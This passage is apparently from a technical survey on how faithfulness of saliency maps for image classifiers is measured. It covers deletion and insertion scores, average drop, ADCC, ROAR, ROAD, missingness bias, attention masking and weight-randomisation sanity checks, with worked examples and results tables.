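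Two other groups have since run the same comparison, with opposite results. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, tested six networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion for every network. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet50 and VGG16, and Grad-CAM beat Score-CAM on both measures for both networks. The table shows the VGG16 figures in percent, with Grad-CAM's first in each cell.

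| Grad-CAM / Score-CAM on VGG16 | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 47.8 / 31.5 | 35.7 / 38.6 | 8.9 / 7.7 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 66.4 / 26.1 | 19.6 / 47.0 | 11.1 / 9.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14.2 / 13.5 | 64.1 / 62.5 | 11.6 / 12.1 |

Grad-CAM's insertion score varies more than threefold across three studies that tested the same kind of network on photographs from the same collection. In two of those studies, Grad-CAM and the method it was compared with differ by less than three points. The details of the procedure evidently affect the score far more than the choice between these two methods.

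Poppi and colleagues' insertion score of 19.6 for Grad-CAM is also suspicious, because a nearly uniform map with no information in it scored 35.7 on the same network. The 27-point lead is therefore probably due in part to a peculiarity of that setup. On their other five networks, the lead was between 2.6 and 12.1 points.

So Score-CAM's advantage in average drop should be given much less weight. Score-CAM may also have a small but real advantage in deletion that does not appear in every setup.

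### A map that keeps the whole photograph

Poppi and colleagues built the nearly uniform map, "Fake-CAM", as a deliberate fake. It gives every pixel the value 1 except the top left one, which gets 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map barely changes it, so the classifier loses almost no confidence. On VGG16, the average drop in confidence was 0.15%, compared with 26.1% for the best real method.

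Fake-CAM also scored higher than Score-CAM on increase in confidence, with 45.5% against 24.8%. The measure counts any rise in probability, however small, and blackening one corner pixel slightly raises the probability in nearly half of the photographs.

Average drop can be gamed like this because it doesn't penalize highlighting too much. Real methods also benefit, because a broader heatmap usually shows the classifier more of the photograph, which usually lowers the drop.

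Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, average gain, which records how much confidence rises, not just how often. Fake-CAM no longer scores well on this measure. Its gain on ResNet50 was 1.6%, against 17.6% for Grad-CAM and 26.6% for Score-CAM. But the test is still circular when a method is designed to maximise the measure used to judge it. Opti-CAM's gain was 68.8%, and deel-ai's *Average Gain*, a page of software documentation, describes Opti-CAM as optimising average gain directly.

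Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that makes it hard to know what counts as a good average drop. They used the hand-drawn box around the object as if it were a saliency map. The average drop was 67.2% when VGG16 was given only the inside of the box and 44.0% when it was given only the outside. By this measure, the background explains the label better than the object does. VGG16 may really rely that much on context, which a localisation score would miss. But the result could also arise because blacking out either part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the network's training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

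Some researchers have since stopped using average drop. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave out both average drop and increase in confidence because of the flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified. They use deletion and insertion instead, but warn that these are imperfect too. Other researchers still report average drop, usually as one of several scores, as *JAFAR* (2025) does.

### ADCC and its successor

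Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with two other measures, so that exploiting just one of them isn't enough to get a good score.

- **Complexity** is, in effect, the average value of the map after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. A map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1.
- **Coherency** measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked photograph. It is the correlation between the old map and the new one, rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match.

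The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and average drop turned around so that higher is always better:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the coherency was 0.828, the complexity 0.222 and the average drop 0.330. The three terms in the bracket are 1.21, 1.29 and 1.49, so the score is 3/3.99, or 0.75. A harmonic mean falls towards zero if any one component does. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost exactly 1, so 1 − complexity is almost 0 and its ADCC is 0.01%. Of the methods compared, Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on VGG-16 and the three ResNets, and Grad-CAM had the highest on the two ResNeXt networks.

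A slightly better fake map can score well on ADCC. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes "HalfCAM", a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which ensure that rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 leaves the map unchanged. Multiplying a photograph by HalfCAM merely darkens it, and a classifier can often still recognise a darker photograph. The complexity is only 0.5, and the coherency is perfect because the map is the same for every image. If the darkening did not reduce the classifier's confidence at all, the ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, the same as Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50.

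Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks, and its ADCC was comparable to that of real methods. A fake method with a lower constant might score higher. With a constant of 0.3 and an average drop of 10%, it would score 0.85, higher than any real method in Poppi and colleagues' tests.

Average drop is the weak component, so Domeniconi and colleagues replace it with a score called ROAD and name the new combination ARCC. To compute ROAD, they take the probability after removing a fraction of the least salient pixels and subtract the probability after removing the same fraction of the most salient pixels. They average this difference over several fractions. In the four-patch example, removing one, two and three patches gives differences of 0.8 − 0.3, 0.6 − 0.2 and 0.2 − 0.1, which average 0.33.

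Removing the least salient pixels first is the insertion test run backwards, so ROAD amounts to the insertion score minus the deletion score, apart from the choice of steps and how the removed pixels are filled in. If a map is uninformative, removing its most salient pixels first damages the photograph about as much as removing its least salient pixels first, so ROAD and the harmonic mean are both near zero. With a ROAD of 0.01, HalfCAM's ARCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 100), or about 0.03.

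Domeniconi and colleagues compared metrics on two sets of artificial images with known answers. Average drop agreed with those answers least on both sets. ARCC agreed best on one set and about as well as plain ROAD did on the other.

It isn't obvious that ARCC should include its other two components, coherency and complexity. A method that returned the same small spot for every photograph would have perfect coherency and very low complexity, but its maps would explain nothing. The complexity component can also penalise a faithful map. A map that faithfully marked one of Kelly and Chockler's larger sets of pixels, which covered about half the image on average, would have a complexity of about 0.5, which would lower its score. It is reasonable to want a heatmap to be brief, but brevity is not faithfulness, and a single combined score doesn't show which of the two a method has achieved.

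### Whether the scores are consistent

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether tests of this kind give stable results in the first place. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and compared four saliency methods. They also included an edge detector, which marks outlines and never consults the network. Their main measure removes pixels one at a time, up to L = 100, and averages the loss of probability:

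[1/(L + 1)] · Σ_k (p_0 − p_k)

With the most salient pixels first, this is essentially a deletion score turned upside down, so higher is better.

Tomsett and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each of the 10,000 test pictures and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if every ranking is the same and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in any setting was 0.48, with the edge detector included, which ranked low on most pictures. Without it, the highest value was 0.37. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average colour, the corresponding values were 0.22 and 0.13.

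A low alpha can result from measurement error or from one method really being more faithful on some pictures and less faithful on others. Alpha doesn't distinguish between them. The averages over 10,000 pictures were precise, but in either case the method with the best average may well not give the best map for a new picture.

Reversing the order of removal gave a more damaging result. When the most salient pixels were removed first, gradient × input was the best method with the average colour filling the gaps, and SHAP was the best with random colours. When the least salient pixels were removed first, which should cause little loss if the map is faithful, gradient × input came last, and the edge detector was one of the two best even though it uses no information about the network. This second test corresponds to roughly the last tenth of an insertion curve.

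Tomsett and colleagues convincingly attribute an edge detector's good score to a property of the pictures rather than of the classifier. The detector ranks flat areas such as sky lowest, and painting over them with an average colour destroys little information.

The correlations between metrics support the same conclusion. For SHAP, the two orders of removal mostly disagreed about which pictures had good maps, since their scores had a correlation of 0.77 across pictures and a high score is good in one test but bad in the other. They probably disagreed because the classifier loses confidence quickly on some pictures whichever pixels are removed. Frogs, for example, tended to have better scores than other classes when the most salient pixels were removed first and worse scores when the least salient were removed first. To that extent, the tests measure how easily the classifier loses confidence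 on a picture instead of how good the map is. Subtracting one order's score from the other's, as ROAD does, should cancel some of this effect.

Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and very small images, and they present their results as proof only that such metrics can be unreliable. Gomez and Mouchère later repeated the alpha calculation with a larger network, twelve saliency methods, eight metrics and five datasets. To try to raise the agreement, they trained the classifier partly on masked images like those in the tests and used a training loss meant to make its confidence better match its accuracy.

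Alpha rose by about 0.07 on average, but the effect varied widely. On photographs of cars, alpha for average drop in deletion rose from 0.07 to 0.36, while alpha for ordinary average drop fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Even where alpha rises, the benchmark describes the retrained classifier, and its ranking of saliency methods may not hold for the original one.

Average drop had a consistency of 0.61 on ordinary car classifiers, higher than any metric in Tomsett and colleagues' study, even though a blank map can get the best score on it. Consistency is therefore far from sufficient for a good test, though it is necessary.

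### When the sharper map is the less faithful one

Despite their faults, these scores can reveal errors that people would miss. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and explained its answers with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, where the signs differ, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond it, so most people would probably have trusted the Grad-CAM++ maps.

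On 200 test images, the sharper maps did worse on all four measures. A random ordering of pixels gives a baseline for two of the measures.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 53.7% | 97.4% | – |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 7.5% | 0.5% | – |

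Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so a map that highlights only the fingers leaves some of it out. The average drop of 97.4% is the most striking figure, but it is the weakest support for this conclusion because the way average drop is calculated favours broad maps. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and they show a smaller difference in the same direction. Both mapping methods also clearly beat the random order, so the Grad-CAM++ maps did identify pixels that the network uses, but missed some.

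The result doesn't mean that Grad-CAM is generally more faithful than Grad-CAM++, because Grad-CAM++ had better deletion and insertion scores on all six networks in Poppi and colleagues' tests. In those tests, Grad-CAM++ produced the broader maps, with an average value of 0.44 on ResNet-50 compared with 0.22 for Grad-CAM. The broader maps therefore scored better in both studies. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' argument that Opti-CAM has poor deletion and insertion scores because these measures favour small, compact maps.

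## The problem of what replaces a deleted pixel

A convolutional network needs a number at every position, so deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another, such as black or the dataset's average colour. The resulting image is unlike anything in the training data. If the class probability then falls, it may be because the evidence is gone or because the image has become too strange to classify, and the deletion score is the same either way.

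In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show how much the strangeness of images with deleted pixels affects a classifier's predictions. They blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and a ResNet-50 labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It made such mistakes whether the missing patches were the most salient, the least salient or random. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, black patches pushed the predictions towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. When a quarter of the image was blacked out, the network's new labels were mostly unrelated to its original ones.

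A test with this fault can't rank saliency maps by faithfulness. Jain and colleagues removed image regions in the order given by four rankings: LIME's rankings for a ResNet-50, for the same architecture trained from another random seed, and for a vision transformer, plus a random ranking. The ResNet-50's label changed about equally fast with all four. This may be partly due to LIME, which also computes its scores from masked images.

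In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a vision transformer correctly labels a brain scan "tumour", but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover other parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. The usual measure of this bias compares how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If p_c is the share of intact images that receive label c and q_c the share of masked ones, then

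bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

Suppose a network labels half of the intact scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones. The bias is 0.1 × log(0.2) + 0.9 × log(1.8), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Some of that bias may be correct, because a network should label more scans "healthy" when masks hide tumours. But the bias persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches unmasked, where the tumours were most likely to be.

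### ROAR: remove the pixels and retrain

One remedy is to retrain the network on images with pixels replaced, so that the altered test images resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because the replaced pixels must have held information that the rest of the image lacked.

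When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of them correctly. A retrained ResNet-50 classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs, so most of the information needed for the label was evidently still in the remaining 10% of the pixels.

The table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, chosen by a map's ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients instead of the gradients themselves, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

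| Ranking | ImageNet accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Random | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4% |

Three of the best-known methods did worse than random, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 65.0%, compared with 66.7% for intact photographs and 38.1% after random removal.

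This failure comes partly from the sign of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. Squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by magnitude, made the three basic methods slightly better than random, which is still poor but differs from the headline result.

### What ROAR measures

ROAR tests a new network trained on the altered images, while the map explains the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method identifies the dataset's key features. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the left ear alone, although the right ear would work just as well. A faithful map marks the left ear. When that ear is removed from the images, a new network learns to use the right ear, so accuracy hardly falls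 and the faithful map gets a bad score.

An unfaithful map can also get a good score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two-pixel images in which the first pixel always equals the label and the second is noise. Suppose a badly trained classifier relies on the second pixel. A faithful map marks that pixel, and a network retrained without it is always right. A map that marks the first pixel for every classifier gets a better score, because a network retrained without that pixel can only guess.

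Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This inference is reasonable for a good classifier, which must have found much of the useful information in its training images. It is weakest for a classifier that relies on something odd, and developers most need a faithful map in that case.

*F-Fidelity* (2024), a variant that needs less compute, fine-tunes the original network instead of training a new one from scratch. The fine-tuned network should stay closer to the original, but it is still a different model.

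### The shape of the mask

Retraining also lets a network learn from which pixels were deleted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces those pixels. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the replaced pixels. Its accuracy stays perfect, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

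They express this with mutual information, the amount (in bits) that one quantity reveals about another. If x′ is the painted image, C the class and M the mask, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. In the example, the class carries 1 bit of information if left and right are equally common. The mask reveals the class completely, so I(M; C) = 1, and the remaining pixels add nothing, so I(x′; C | M) = 0. The paint is easy to see, so the painted image already shows the mask, and I(M; C | x′) is also 0. The painted image therefore still carries the full bit, even though the object is gone. If the fill were impossible to detect, I(M; C | x′) would be 1 and the left side would be 0.

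In practice, the masks that mark which pixels were deleted leak a lot of information about the image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With the best masks, it classified almost 80% of images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

ROAR's comparison with random rankings is unfair because a mask from a real saliency map can reveal a great deal about the label, while a random mask reveals nothing. This leaked information keeps the accuracy up, which counts against the map. It may explain why gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than random, though Hooker and colleagues didn't test for the leak.

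### ROAD: fill the gap from its neighbours

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the mask harder to detect. Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. For example, if the direct neighbours are 6, 6, 12 and 12 and the diagonal ones are all 12, the new value is 36/6 + 48/12 = 10. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect filled pixels by their exact averages.

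The neighbour fill changed the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10. With a constant fill and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants when the most salient pixels were removed first, and the best when the least salient were removed first. With the neighbour fill, it was the best in both orders. The squared and VarGrad versions, which had done well in ROAR, came third and fourth, behind plain Integrated Gradients.

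Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. The rankings with and without retraining were also now similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which lets them test the original network in less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

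The gain in agreement did not carry over to Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs. Without retraining, as ROAD is meant to be used, the correlation between the two orders' rankings fell from 0.32 with a constant fill to −0.03 with the neighbour fill. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves were so close that small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. This is fair, but it weakens the case for ROAD, because improved agreement on CIFAR-10 was one of the main arguments for it.

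Replacing deleted pixels with an average of their neighbours also works best for small gaps. A large gap becomes a smooth blur, which is unusual in a photograph. An image generator can fill a large gap more naturally, but when Rong and colleagues tried one, it gave a dog new markings, so the test added evidence as well as removing it.

### Blurred maps score better

Both ROAR and ROAD favour maps whose highlights form solid blobs. Song and colleagues retrained networks on bird photographs after removing 90% of each one at random. Accuracy was 62.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 5.3% when they removed one rectangle of the same area. Neither mask was based on a classifier, but removing scattered pixels leaves traces of every part of the bird, while removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

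They then blurred real saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the classifier. But it might make a map more accurate, as averaging noisy measurements does, so some of these improvements may be genuine. The results for the random masks are harder to explain this way, because those masks contain no signal for a blur to recover.

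This bias casts doubt on the results of ROAR's clearest winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. This difference in shape may explain some of the two methods' huge lead over randomly chosen pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect for Grad-CAM, which did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own method. The gap closed when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

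*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) avoids replacement values by using an adversarial attack, which alters the image very slightly in the direction that most harms the classification. The test then exchanges altered and original pixels in the order given by the map. The image always looks normal to a person. The paper compares 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and architecture, and ranks SmoothGrad first. However, the attack follows the network's gradient, so the test may favour maps that also follow it. An adversarial image is also far from ordinary input for the network, even if a person can't see the change.

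### Removing patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers allow something closer to real deletion. Each patch token encodes its position, so the network can run on only some of the tokens. Attention masking has the same effect by setting the attention given to the dropped patches to zero and rescaling the remaining weights. If a token's attention weights for three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

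Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer treated in this way mostly kept its original label even after losing large parts of the image, and its predictions did not drift towards mazes and crossword puzzles. The test of LIME rankings now worked as it should. Deleting parts of the image in the order of the transformer's own ranking changed its label fastest, and using the ranking from a transformer trained with another seed was the next fastest. Using the ResNet-50's ranking or the random one had little effect.

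Transformers can drop whole patches from their input but nothing smaller, and convolutional networks can't drop any part of theirs. Many researchers don't drop patches even when they can. Kibria and Lafond, for example, deleted patches of their bird photographs by filling them with the median colour of the training set. This is a milder choice than black, but a flat square is still unusual in a photograph.

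Attention masking may not remove the bias completely. Sridhar and colleagues compared it with a correction to the network's output that replaces the logits z with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's label for the intact one. On medical data, this often left less bias than attention masking did. But they also fit W and b to images in which the mask hides the decisive evidence, and for those images the prediction should change. The correction could therefore conceal some of the effects that a deletion test is supposed to detect.

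### Four ways to delete part of a breast scan

The choice of replacement can decide whether a saliency method appears to work. Poolpol and colleagues used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a network that applies a vision transformer to each slice and combines the slices with a second transformer. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 samples, deleting patches in four ways.

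The "black" and "white" fills were ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of any test scan. The third fill was the lowest intensity in the scan, and the fourth method was attention masking. The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods, and lower scores are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
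| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When black squares replaced the removed patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was far better than random. The gap widened mainly because removing random patches did much less damage when the network no longer processed black squares, while Grad-CAM's score hardly changed.

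The study averages over three classes, so a network that gave every scan the same three probabilities would score exactly 1/3. The score of 0.355 is only slightly higher, so with black patches in random places, the network could probably hardly tell one scan from another after the first few deletions.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch from the computation entirely and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, since a biased test can also produce clear differences. Some constant fills separate the methods nearly as well. Filling with the scan's minimum value separated Grad-CAM from the random order by 0.153, compared with 0.176 for attention masking. Much of the trouble with "black" may come from its extreme value.

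The random order may also be too weak a baseline, because it scatters deletions over the scan, while a saliency map tends to concentrate them. Song and colleagues' rectangles suggest a fairer comparison, in which the random deletions also form a solid block.

### Maps for one class and maps for all

A deletion test follows the probability of one class, so it favours methods whose maps depend on the class, such as Grad-CAM, over methods whose maps do not, such as attention rollout and last-layer attention. Poolpol and colleagues therefore built a class-agnostic version of each gradient-based method by averaging its maps over the three classes.

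Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage. Its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Gradient attention rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as last-layer attention at 0.407 and attention rollout at 0.413. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that some of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class rather than from finding important regions better. However, the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, whereas the originals discard negative values, so some of Grad-CAM's loss may come from that change.

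All these results come from one diagnostic task and one architecture, and the network was right on only 57% of the test samples. Poolpol and colleagues reply, correctly, that a map should be faithful to a model however good the model is, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger network.

### Why did HiResCAM do worse?

HiResCAM has a guarantee that Grad-CAM lacks, but it scored worse under attention masking, with 0.417 against Grad-CAM's 0.336, where lower is better. The confidence intervals don't overlap. It also scored worse on insertion, with 0.583 against 0.637, where higher is better.

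HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't extend to the breast MRI network, because the patches pass through attention layers and a second transformer before they reach the output. In that network, HiResCAM's values need not add up to the logit or predict the effect of removing a patch, so the result doesn't contradict the guarantee.

This explains how HiResCAM could do worse than Grad-CAM, but Poolpol and colleagues don't explain why it did. The derivatives for individual patches may be noisy in such a network, and Grad-CAM's averaging may remove some of the noise. Or the test may give higher scores to broad, smooth maps, as ROAR and ROAD do. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than HiResCAM's.

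Both explanations are conjectures, and one result counts against them. Among the class-agnostic versions, HiResCAM scored better than Grad-CAM (0.421 against 0.475), so averaging the derivatives doesn't always help. One could blur HiResCAM's maps and repeat the deletion test. If the scores didn't improve, smoothness would be an unlikely explanation. If they did, a further test would be needed to tell whether the blur had removed noise or only made the maps more blob-like, which the deletion test rewards.

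## Checking whether a map depends on the trained model

Deletion tests change the image but not the network. Researchers can also keep the image, replace the network with one that has learned nothing useful, such as one with random weights, and see whether the map changes. If the heatmap for a photo of a husky looks the same for both networks, it can't show what the trained network learned about huskies.

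In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this kind. In the weight test, they replaced the weights of a trained network's last layer with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then did the same to each earlier layer in turn, until the whole network was random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

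The label test compared the saliency maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

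### Which methods passed

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it on the signed maps and on their absolute values. They also used SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

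The result can depend on whether the maps are compared with their signs or by absolute value. Take an image of four pixels with the values 9, 6, 3 and 1, and a map that multiplies each pixel by its derivative. If the trained network's derivatives are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the map is [9, −6, 3, −1]. If random weights change the derivatives to 1, 1, −1 and 1, the map becomes [9, 6, −3, 1]. The absolute values are the same, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the rank correlation is 0.2, and it averages 0 over all possible combinations of signs in the second map.

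Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients behaved similarly on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute correlation stayed high. People could still make out the bird in the heatmap after several blocks of layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass both tests. Guided backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the weight test, guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, whichever layers were randomized. In the label test they changed, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that every method it tested that leaves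 the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did. This similarity may be partly an artefact, because SSIM equals 1 wherever both maps are blank, and rectified maps often have large blank areas.

### Why outlines survive random weights

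The gradient map of an untrained convolutional network can outline the object. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, with higher values being brighter. An arbitrary, untrained filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its right-hand neighbour, which gives 1, 1, 1, −3, 5, 5, 5. A ReLU sets the negative value to zero, and the network's score is the sum of the results. The derivatives of this score with respect to the six inner pixels are 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1. Across these pixels, the gradient map is flat except at the edge between dark and bright.

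Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a 3-by-3 filter. In a uniform area, all the units around a pixel are on or off together, so neighbouring pixels get the same derivative. At an edge, some units switch, and the derivative changes. Multiplying by the input also preserves shapes. A black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline.

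An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People find such pictures persuasive because many of the sharp edges in a photograph belong to the object, which they already expect to matter.

### What a pass is worth

Wang and colleagues ran the weight test on Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and reported that all three passed. Their evidence is a figure in which the heatmaps change as more layers become random. They gave no similarity scores and didn't run the label test. The figure suggests that the maps depend on the weights but doesn't show how much, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on visual inspection.

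A stronger pass would still be limited evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned new random noise each time would pass perfectly. Grad-CAM also passes, yet it highlighted the band of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected from the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls both tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Can a faithful map fail?

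A map may not always need to pass this check to be faithful. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network must use the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the rest of the image is black, so faithful maps for the two networks could look alike. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

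They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group of classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for one that had not been fine-tuned. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

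This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, though Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye. It is weaker evidence that the method is useful in practice. If a trained and an untrained network give nearly the same map for an ordinary photograph, that map reveals little about what the trained network learned, whatever the reason for the similarity.

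*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did badly in the weight test. But it clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in a test that replaced the most salient patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred ones and measured the effect on the prediction. Several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, also clearly beat those three methods in the second test.

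Part of the conflict comes from noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of two matching patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole factor. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed patch averages and non-negative covariance, maps with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. A speckled gradient map can therefore score well simply because it is speckled.

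The rest comes from the trained lower layers, which stay in place when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers are, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay important. For example, if a unit has two inputs with activations of 10 and 1, and draws both weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker input makes the larger contribution, in absolute size, in only about 6% of draws.

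Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with the originals. Because the network had barely changed, a faithful map should barely have changed either, yet it would score poorly on the test. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

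### The revised tests

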